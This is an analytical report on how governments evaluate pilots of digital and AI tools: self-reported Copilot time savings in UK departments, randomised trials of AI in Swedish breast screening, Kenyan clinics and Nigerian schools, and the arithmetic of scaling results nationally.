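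Both mTrac and DHIS2 relied on outside money and expertise for years, although donor dependence is often blamed for the failure of pilots. Another common explanation is that pilots cannot exchange data with other systems. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China spent about 100 million dollars on a national disease-reporting system that was separate from hospitals' own records, so doctors had to supply the same information twice. By the end of 2010 the system was nevertheless running in 68,000 facilities, including 97 per cent of hospitals at county level and above. The government was alarmed by the epidemic and had the money and legal powers to impose the system, but the same design would probably have made a small charity's project fail.

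A system can also have all the recommended features and achieve little. Abdi and colleagues observe that programmes that reached national scale in Africa tended to belong to the government, run on basic phones and fit existing reporting systems. RapidSMS in Rwanda, which community health workers used to report on mothers and children, had all three features. Yet a study of records from 461 health centres found that the use of maternal and child health services rose only in districts that also received more staff, equipment, training and supervision. These districts were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that national reach should not be treated as success.

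Who wrote the record also matters. McCann and a co-author of *Beyond pilotitis* worked for UNICEF in Uganda, which supported mTrac. Wilson ran an organisation that promotes principles for better digital projects. Their first-hand knowledge makes their accounts valuable on matters such as who paid for what, but they also had reasons to view the moratorium and the projects that survived it favourably. The teams behind the 23 projects that went nowhere have published much less.

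### Whether to stop the pilots

The case for a moratorium rests on burdens that fall outside individual projects. Each new pilot takes a little of the ministry's attention and adds another database for somebody to merge later. Sponsors also understate their own costs, as Huang and colleagues note, by leaving out donated equipment, discounts from phone companies and staff time. After the first few dozen pilots, people may learn very little from another one. Patty Mechael, who then headed the mHealth Alliance, said in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *mHealth Pilotitis* that further pilots were justified only for completely new uses of phones. Mechael argued that almost anything can be made to work in a pilot with enough attention and resources. For the same reason, a programme that works when a charity delivers it may not work when a government does.

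In the same article, Ken Warman of the Gates Foundation pointed out a different weakness, which is that most pilots run out of money before the tool becomes part of health workers' daily routine. The same project can have both weaknesses, with too many engineers on site in the first month and none left in the second year. Warman's point supports running fewer and longer pilots, but it doesn't support a ban.

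Pilots also prevent bad expansions, and one in Uganda saved the health service from buying something that did not work. Researchers tested a new way to check the households of tuberculosis patients for further cases, with sputum samples collected at home and results sent by text message. They chose at random which households got it. *mHealth to improve implementation of TB contact investigation* reports that the new method did not increase the number of people who completed the checks or the number of cases found. The researchers attributed this to staff often not delivering the method as planned and to the expense of starting and maintaining it. In a Kenyan trial with 538 adults starting HIV treatment, by contrast, weekly text messages raised the share whose virus was under control from 48 to 57 per cent.

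Tomlinson and colleagues proposed that no mHealth tool should go national without two good trials under favourable conditions, two under ordinary ones, further research on whether others can deliver it as designed, and information on its costs. They noted that no mHealth tool met this standard in 2013. A government that applied it would have blocked mTrac, perhaps for years. That seems too strict for a cheap reporting tool that replaces a paper form, but the delay would have been justified for a purchase on the scale of Peru's.

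Central control also has drawbacks. According to one reader of McCann's article, the health ministry of another East African country made a remote district replace a regional system that worked well. The replacement was an unfinished version of DHIS that local staff neither trusted nor knew how to use. The same reader worried that approval would go to the best-connected applicants and shut out small teams. Another reader said Rwanda already had a milder arrangement, in which a steering group reviewed each new project.

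Much of Uganda's trouble came from incompatible data and unplanned demands on the ministry. A government can address both without halting all new pilots by requiring each one to supply its data in the national format from the first day and to pay for the officials' time it uses. McCann argued in 2012 that a failed pilot's data should at least feed into a national system, because the combined data can be useful even if the project was not.

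## Trials that rely on users' own reports

When a government gives its staff an AI assistant, the easiest way to evaluate it is to ask them how much time they saved. Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot used this method. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, where it drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches files the user has permission to open.

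The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 staff in 12 public organisations from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) also reports time savings, but no robust evidence that these had made the department more productive.

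### Where the 26 minutes came from

Near the end of the cross-government trial, 7,115 users answered a survey. Each ticked a band for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each band, counted everyone in the top band as saving 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

Capping the top band at an hour was cautious, but it is less clear that the people who replied were typical of the whole group. The 7,115 respondents were about 36 per cent of licence holders, and they probably used Copilot more than most. Only 2 per cent of them had not used it at all, whereas about 20 per cent of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too harsh, since some satisfied users ignore surveys too.

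The survey also had no comparison group, and nobody timed any work. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved. Ministers nevertheless told the UK Parliament that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* described the saving as equal to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That figure matches 13 days times 20,000 staff, divided by about 230 working days. If it was calculated this way, it depends on the assumption that staff who did not answer the survey saved as much time as those who did.

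### Correcting for wasted work

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 per cent of its Copilot licences to volunteers and 30 per cent to randomly chosen staff, so that the pilot would include people who had not asked for the tool. For one week in November 2024, it asked licence holders to keep a diary of each task they used Copilot for. They recorded how long the task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, and whether they used the result. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent, covering more than 1,400 tasks.

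The evaluators knew whether people had used the result, so they could correct the estimate of time saved. Suppose an official expects a briefing to take 30 minutes and finishes it in 10 with Copilot, which saves 20 minutes. A second official spends the same 10 minutes but throws the draft away because it is no good. Without a correction, this also counts as 20 minutes saved. The department instead counted the 10 minutes as a loss, because the official had spent them and still had nothing to use. The average saving for the two tasks is then (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 minutes, rather than 20. At these speeds, Copilot would save no time if staff threw away two drafts in every three.

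The evaluators also counted a task as a loss if someone did it only because they had Copilot. The table gives the average hours saved per task for some of the uses in the diaries, starting with those whose savings fell most after the corrections.

| Task | As reported | After counting unused results as losses | After also counting extra tasks as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
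| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Generating images looked like one of the better uses of Copilot until the evaluators accounted for how many images went unused. Editing held up well under that correction, but its estimated time saving fell by more than an hour per task once they excluded work that staff would not otherwise have done. The second correction may be too severe, because some of that extra work may have been worth doing, such as when an official has a report checked for the first time because Copilot makes it easy.

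Multiplying each average by the number of such tasks in the diaries gives a rough total. The full correction cuts the savings from around four and a half hours per diary to around two. Two hours a week is 24 minutes per working day, close to the cross-government figure. The department's evaluators warn against comparing results between departments, because their methods and aims differed. Still, the two evaluations seem to differ less on how much time was saved than on what that time achieved.

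### Where quality fell

The evaluators also watched 11 officials do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know which officials had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes taken, with / without Copilot | Accuracy, with / without | Quality, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
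| Writing emails | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate, so the time saved could easily be lost if a colleague had to correct them. They were slower and worse at data analysis, although people had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them a lot of time on it.

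The evaluators concluded that the sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and took this to suggest that bias had little effect on the time savings. That seems too generous, since they also reported that the results for slides and data analysis conflicted with the diaries. The sessions were also too small to settle the matter, with only two or three people on each side of a comparison. One person who was unusually bad at Excel could have produced the difference.

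The department's control group was the five officials who did the tasks without Copilot and six others who gave their views, five in a focus group and one by email. The evaluators found them by asking licence holders to name a colleague in a similar job. Those six had not noticed colleagues with Copilot becoming more productive, but six people's impressions are weak evidence about a whole department. The evaluators add that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it. It is therefore still unclear whether Copilot raised productivity.

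### From minutes saved to public value

Picking some staff at random was a good way to offset volunteers' enthusiasm, but many of those picked did not fill in the diary. If the department split its licences 70 to 30 as planned, about 35 per cent of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18 per cent of the others. Volunteers therefore wrote 82 per cent of the diaries. The evaluators did not reweight the results because they found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but their published tests do not compare the time each group saved. On an average working day, only about 30 per cent of all licence holders used Copilot.

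Every estimate also depends on a guess about how long the same work would have taken without Copilot. In the example of the two briefings, suppose the work would really have taken 20 minutes rather than 30. The successful draft would then have saved 10 minutes and the discarded one wasted 10, so the average saving would be zero. People who like a tool, or hope to keep it, have a reason to guess high.

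Checking and editing the output cancelled some of the time savings in an earlier Australian government trial of Copilot, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. Colleagues can also lose time, which a user's diary does not record. An official who writes a briefing in half the time may save the office no time if five people then have to read a version that is twice as long.

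Even when a time saving is real, it helps the public only if staff put the time to use. Some staff interviewed at the British department spent it on more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. In the Australian trial, only around 40 per cent of participants could move time to higher-value work.

Whether the public benefits from the time saved depends partly on how an office organises its work. Suppose six caseworkers each save 26 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours between them. If their manager gives the team more cases, applicants may get their decisions sooner. But if every decision has to wait for one lawyer's approval, the drafts will just wait longer for the lawyer. The saved time may also come in five-minute gaps between meetings, which are hard for a manager to reassign. To see whether the public gained anything, evaluators would need to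 measure completed cases, waiting times and errors, and compare them with those of similar teams without the tool.

### Stronger evaluations

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system and jobcentres, also took part in the cross-government trial. Its own evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 staff without a licence. The evaluators wrote their analysis plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick whichever result looked best.

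The evaluators estimated an unadjusted saving of 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health barely changed this, but adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimate to 19 minutes, the figure in the summary. Adjusting for enthusiasm more often shrinks an effect. The evaluators suggest that keen people may spend longer on tasks without Copilot, for instance because they take more trouble over an email, so an unadjusted comparison would understate the saving.

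Users rated their initial interest after months with the tool, when a good experience could have coloured their memory. The two groups also differed greatly in interest, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. A range of 10 to 19 minutes is a fairer summary than 19 alone.

It is also unclear whether 19 minutes is a person's total daily saving. The evaluators averaged across eight kinds of task, and 19 is roughly the mean of the eight estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but when the survey asked users directly, only 30 per cent put their daily saving above one hour.

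Of the participants who had saved time, 89 per cent said they used it for other work tasks, and around 60 per cent said they used it to improve their work or to plan. This is better evidence than the cross-government trial offered, although nobody measured the extra work. This trial also left out front-line staff, such as those in jobcentres, whose work affects the public most directly.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, went further by allocating 3,000 licences at random. Participants saved about 60 minutes a week after analysts adjusted for uneven use and survey bias, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. Random allocation reduces the bias from keen volunteers, but the estimate still relies on users' reports. A randomised trial that measures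 the work itself, with and without the tool, can avoid both problems.

### What user reports are good for

Surveys and diaries cost little, and an office can complete them within weeks. Speed matters because the product keeps changing. During the cross-government trial, Microsoft added agents, which are assistants that staff can connect to particular documents and data. A slower study might have produced results for a version no longer in use.

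The time savings needed to cover the licence fee are also small. If a licence costs 30 dollars a month and an official's time costs, say, 40 dollars an hour, Copilot needs to free up 45 minutes a month for useful work, or about two minutes per working day. Even the lowest estimates above are well over that. However, the calculation leaves out training and mistakes, and it treats freed time as money. The department still pays the same salaries, so its spending falls only if it can cut other costs, such as overtime or agency staff.

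User reports are particularly useful for finding out who benefits. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff in human resources and communications found many uses for Copilot, while legal and policy staff, who often need every word to be right, found fewer. Neurodivergent staff, such as those with ADHD or dyslexia, were more satisfied than others and more likely to recommend it.

The statistical evidence for that last finding is fairly weak. The evaluators ran 14 tests on health and disability, and three came out significant, at a threshold where one or two probably would by chance. The interviews make the finding more convincing. One person with a hearing disability said they could finally take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something, and users in the other two evaluations described similar benefits.

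Even without a comparison group, a survey can also reveal problems, such as confusing guidance, that managers should fix before expanding a pilot. Some of the department's staff confused the licensed Copilot with a separate chatbot that they could also use, and were unsure what information they could safely enter. Several avoided the tool as a result.

Governments can lose the advantage of speed by publishing slowly. From December 2024 to March 2025, the Department for Business and Trade also tested an assistant it had built itself. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out 18 months after the test ended, by which time a new department had replaced the old one.

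### What governments decided

According to Microsoft, which sells Copilot, nine of the 12 British organisations kept their licences and the government expanded to 31,000 licences. The Department for Business and Trade withdrew its licences when the pilot ended. In September 2025 it was still assessing value for money (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version with fewer features in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation of the paid version.

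*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that, after a pilot, HMRC planned to issue 32,000 licences in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. The projected saving from the pilot was two million hours a year, or 40 hours for each of 50,000 licences. That is a little under an hour a week, in line with the cautious estimate from HMRC's randomly allocated licences. In April 2026, HMRC's head of AI put the number issued at 29,000 (Think Digital Partners, 2026). *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger expansion, which followed a 30,000-person trial with a reported saving of 43 minutes a day.

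Pennsylvania's pilot produced the largest reported time saving. For a year, about 175 state employees in 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, most often to draft emails and other text. In an exit survey, according to Government Technology, they reported saving 95 minutes a day, which is about a fifth of a working day. The state's own report, *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges that the participants were volunteers who were not representative of the workforce, and that 136 of them gave direct feedback.

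When Pennsylvania announced an expansion, it cited the 95 minutes as one of the pilot's "clear benefits" without giving those limits alongside the figure. *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the state had extended generative AI to 3,000 employees, with another 6,500 in training. Policy analysts at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Nihill that other organisations could learn from the pilot. They praised its clear metrics and pointed out that it is better to discover a tool's inaccuracies before every employee is using it.

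Both points are fair, and a pilot of this kind can reasonably support a cautious expansion, but it is a poor basis for forecasting savings across a whole workforce. Pennsylvania could get a better estimate by comparing the work of employees who already have the tool with that of similar colleagues still in training. This comparison would be harder in Massachusetts because the state announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

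## Randomised trials of AI in public services

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI in Swedish breast screening, Kenyan clinics and Nigerian schools, measuring outcomes for patients and pupils rather than relying on users' own reports. Only the Swedish trial's listed funding includes government money. Foundations paid for the other two, and the Kenyan clinics were private. India's government sent AI weather forecasts to 38 million farmers but did not choose the recipients at random.

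### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly offers mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to women aged 40 to 74, and two radiologists normally read each woman's images. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software, Transpara, gave each woman's images a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

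| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

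The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one. They tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise this rate by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI therefore narrowly met the 20 per cent limit, but the fall could be due to chance. The ecancer news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12 per cent reduction as an established effect.

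The evidence that radiologists with AI found more cancers at screening is stronger than the evidence on how much this helped the women. They found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Standard screening would probably have caught many of the others at the next round, though finding them early may make treatment easier. Some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show that women benefited, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, even a harmless one. It would take much longer to learn whether fewer women die.

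In September 2024, before the trial's final results were available, the advisory council on medical methods in Skåne, the region where the trial took place, concluded that an AI system and one radiologist could read screening mammograms (Region Skåne's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024)). The council could not yet draw a conclusion about interval cancers. It also found that AI would not save money in any scenario it examined, because radiologists spend so little time on each woman's images that reading them is already cheap. The main attraction was that scarce radiologists could do other work. The council asked clinics that adopted AI to track patients' quality of life and deaths.

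By May 2025 at least six Swedish regions planned to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Sjödin's (2025) presentation. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many regions have since started. Other countries wanted their own evidence. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health (2025) had recruited about 57,000 of a planned 140,000 women for its study by December 2025 and was already discussing how quickly to introduce AI. England launched a trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

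### Clinical advice in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the consultation. It shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

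*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool, while 51 others used the same records without it. The trial randomised officers rather than patients because what an officer learned from the tool could affect how they treated later patients without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

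The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the comparison group's.

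Michigan Public's NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily conclude that fewer patients in the AI group got worse, but the raw figures do not show this.

Kenyan family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the AI tool. However, the researchers found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how many adults learned that they had high blood pressure. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the officers' notes rather than in the care they gave.

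The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 patients, about 14 times as many as the trial had. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. Mateen is now working to bring the tool to health systems in other countries, so it may spread before anyone knows whether it makes patients healthier.

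### Tutoring in Nigeria

The largest measured benefit came from an after-school programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), describes the trial. First-year senior pupils, typically aged 15, were invited to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and about half of those eligible signed up. The researchers chose 657 of these volunteers by lottery and offered them twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer, starting from a prompt that made the chatbot act as a tutor, while a teacher kept them on task. The other 671 volunteers had only their normal lessons.

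Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 59 per cent of the comparison group. They also did better in the school's own end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

The paper equates these gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because it implies that a normal year in a Nigerian school raises scores by only about 0.16 standard deviations. The two-year estimate also comes from the total score, which included questions about AI and digital skills that the comparison group had little chance to learn.

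Drop-out is a more serious problem. Only 64 per cent of the pupils with a place took the final test, compared with 50 per cent of the others. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remained positive and significant after standard corrections for this. In the worst case, though, the programme's extra test-takers, about a fifth of those it tested, were all among its strongest pupils. By a rough calculation, removing the top fifth of a typical spread of scores lowers the average by almost 0.4 standard deviations, more than the whole effect. The worst case is unlikely, but pupils with better marks did attend more sessions, so some bias in the programme's favour is plausible. The result also depends heavily on one large school. Without it, the effect on the total score falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and is only weakly significant.

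The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 hours of extra, supervised English. The researchers doubt that time with a teacher explains the gain, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. They recommend testing this by having teachers tutor some pupils without the technology. The Mastercard Foundation supported the study. It cost about 48 dollars per pupil, although adding one more pupil would have cost only 9 dollars.

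### Monsoon forecasts in India

Indian farmers lose money if they sow too early and the rains then stop. In May and June 2025, the agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The year before, the non-profit PxD, which helps governments advise farmers by phone, sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, according to its *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*.

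As part of the roll-out, researchers ran an experiment in the state of Odisha. They randomly chose 57 administrative blocks where farmers would receive recorded phone calls as well as texts, and 61 where they would receive only texts. Both groups received the forecasts, so the experiment can show whether the calls help, but not whether the forecasts raise farmers' earnings.

The best evidence for that comes from an earlier trial in the state of Telangana. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig, 2024) describes how researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, crop insurance or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed their decisions, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced that forecast using advances in weather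 modelling, not the AI system of 2025. J-PAL, a network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that the forecast was right about 73 per cent of the time when researchers checked it against fifty years of records.

Applying this result to a new forecast is reasonable up to a point. Anyone can check a forecast against the weather, and the AI system correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance in 2025. If a new forecast is at least as accurate and arrives as early, farmers may well respond similarly. But a text message from a ministry may persuade fewer people than a researcher's visit. The economist Michael Kremer estimates that farmers probably gain more than 100 dollars for each dollar the government spends (PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*). This is a projection, and the 2025 programme did not measure the actual return.

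### Costs, uptake and knock-on effects

Even a trial that shows a system works may provide little evidence of what it will cost in ordinary use. In Kenya, the language model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But the 4 cents does not cover building the tool into the records, maintaining it or training staff, so the tool may not save money overall. In Sweden, a 44 per cent cut in reading did not lower costs.

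Uptake can also change when the researchers leave. The Kenyan trial was realistic in this respect, because the tool ran automatically and nobody rewarded officers for following its advice. In Nigeria, trained monitors recorded attendance at every session and reported problems as they arose. Even so, the pupils, all volunteers, attended only 72 per cent of sessions on average. If an education ministry made the programme compulsory, it would include many pupils who had turned it down.

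The effects on the rest of the service are easy to overlook. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 Swedish women, radiologists recalled 2.2 per cent of those in the AI group for further tests and 2.0 per cent of the others, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. If that gap is real, a programme that screens 250,000 women a year would carry out 500 more assessments. Breast radiologists may have to do many of them, using up some of the time they had saved. More diagnoses also mean more operations. The next section covers whether any of these results would hold in other places or at a larger scale.

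### When the model changes

An AI product may be out of date before the results of its trial appear, a problem that is rare in drug trials. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its final results came out in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman took part. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics since December 2024.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an old and a new version of a model on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, for which they already knew who had developed cancer. The old version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version to 93.5 per cent. For the 200 interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed or which had grown later, the results were almost the same, at 45.0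 and 44.5 per cent.

Although the averages were similar, the new version raised 23 of the interval cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 others from it. So after an upgrade, a programme could miss as many cancers as before, but in different women.

The saving in radiologists' time depends much less on the software version. If two radiologists had read the images with the highest score and one had read the rest, the old version would have cut the number of readings by 44.9 per cent and the new one by 44.6 per cent, based on the Norwegian scores. Both figures are close to the 44 per cent in the Swedish trial. Most of the saving comes from the rule that about nine in ten women need only one reader, which a hospital can keep when it changes the software. The number of cancers found depends more on the model and on how radiologists respond to its marks.

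In Kenya, too, the workflow may have mattered more than the model. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the experts considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716. Even a perfect model could have improved only 82 of these alerts, so training officers or presenting the advice differently might have achieved more. A better model could still help by catching problems for which GPT-4o raised no alert.

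An earlier study of nearly the same tool had broadly similar results. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found that officers with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They concluded that these reductions depended on fitting the tool into the officers' work and actively encouraging them to use it. The team came from Penda Health and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

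The researchers tested the Nigerian programme as a whole, including its prompts and teachers. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish study in which a chatbot harmed learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, but did better with prompts that made it act like a tutor. A school that gave pupils a newer chatbot without the prompts or supervision could not count on the same gains.

A model can also change during a trial. Copilot was a free public product that Microsoft could update at any time. The Kenyan paper lists its model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled in April and may have had a different version. The comparison is still fair after an update if both groups are in the trial at the same time, but the result is an average across the versions used. Without a record of the update dates, researchers can't tell which version worked best.

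### Whether trials are too slow

The argument against waiting for trial results is that delay can harm people. About 250,000 women a year attend Norway's screening programme. If AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women there, as it did in Sweden, each year of delay would mean about 350 cancers found later or not at all. The results may also be out of date by the time they arrive. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability" and expect newer models to do better. A government that rejected AI Consult because of the trial might be rejecting a tool that developers would now build differently.

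Tests of the model alone, by contrast, are quick but can mislead. The trial of AI Consult did not show that patients recovered more often, although the tool gave mostly sound advice and improved officers' notes. A government could have taken the better advice and notes as proof that more patients would recover. The trial also ruled out a large benefit, which is useful to a health ministry with other ways to spend its money.

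An old trial is still partly useful if the workflow stays the same. A hospital that upgrades its screening software can run the new version on stored images, as the Norwegian team did, and look for signs that it is worse. This requires no new patients, but it can't show how radiologists would react to the new version's marks. The old result is much less useful when a better model changes the workflow. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford professor who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI might one day draft the officer's notes or talk to patients directly. Neither the trial nor a test on stored records could show whether either use was safe.

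Much of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes and publication rather than from randomisation. The Swedish researchers had to wait two years after each woman's mammogram to count interval cancers, and any study of that outcome would have to do the same. They published the workload results in 2023 and the full detection results in 2025, and Skåne's council acted before the trial ended. In Kenya, enrolment took 12 weeks and follow-up two more, but the journal received the paper five months later and accepted it in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled. A government that runs its own trial could read the results as soon as the analysis is done and expand in stages while it waits for the slower outcomes.

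## When a trial result holds elsewhere and at larger scale

The Swedish, Kenyan and Nigerian trials each covered only one region, clinic network or city, but a government considering a scale-up needs to know what a system would do for everyone else. A ministry can use simple arithmetic to adjust the results for some differences, but it also has to ask why the system worked and who will run it after the researchers leave.

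### Reweighting a pilot result

Imagine an AI tool that saves caseworkers 10 minutes a day in offices with digital records and 2 minutes in offices that still use paper. If all the offices are the same size, the average saving across any set of them is each group's share multiplied by its effect, added up over the groups:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + ...

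In the pilot, 80 per cent of the offices have digital records, so the average saving is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4 minutes. Nationally, only 30 per cent do, so the average would be (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 2) = 4.4 minutes. The average saving falls by almost half, even though the tool works as well in each kind of office as it did in the pilot. For 50,000 caseworkers, the tool would save about 3,700 hours a day instead of 7,000.

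The result depends on choosing the right groups. *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021) gives the usual condition that analysts must account for enough characteristics to make people inside and outside the trial interchangeable. In the example, a digital office outside the pilot must respond like a digital office inside it. If the pilot's digital offices also had unusually good managers, who were responsible for half the saving, digital offices elsewhere would save 5 minutes rather than 10, and the national average would be 2.9 minutes.

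The pilot must also have included enough offices of each kind. If it covered 40 offices, only eight of them used paper, so the estimate of 2 minutes is imprecise. This imprecision affects the national average much more than the pilot's, because paper offices count for 70 per cent of the national average but only a fifth of the pilot's. If their true saving could be from 0 to 4 minutes, the national average could be from 3.0 to 5.8. If the pilot had included no paper offices, the formula could not give a national figure, however many digital offices took part.

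Applying the result at larger scale requires two further assumptions. The effect within each group must stay the same as the system spreads, and the result in one office must not depend on how many other offices have the system.

### What changes at larger scale

Different people often deliver the system at larger scale, as when an ordinary IT help desk takes over from the supplier's engineers. Skilled staff also become harder to find. A health service can probably find three excellent trainers for three hospitals, but for three hundred hospitals it would have to accept less experienced people or pay more. If weaker support cut the savings in the example from 10 and 2 minutes to 6 and 1, the national average would be 2.5 minutes, less than a third of the pilot's 8.4.

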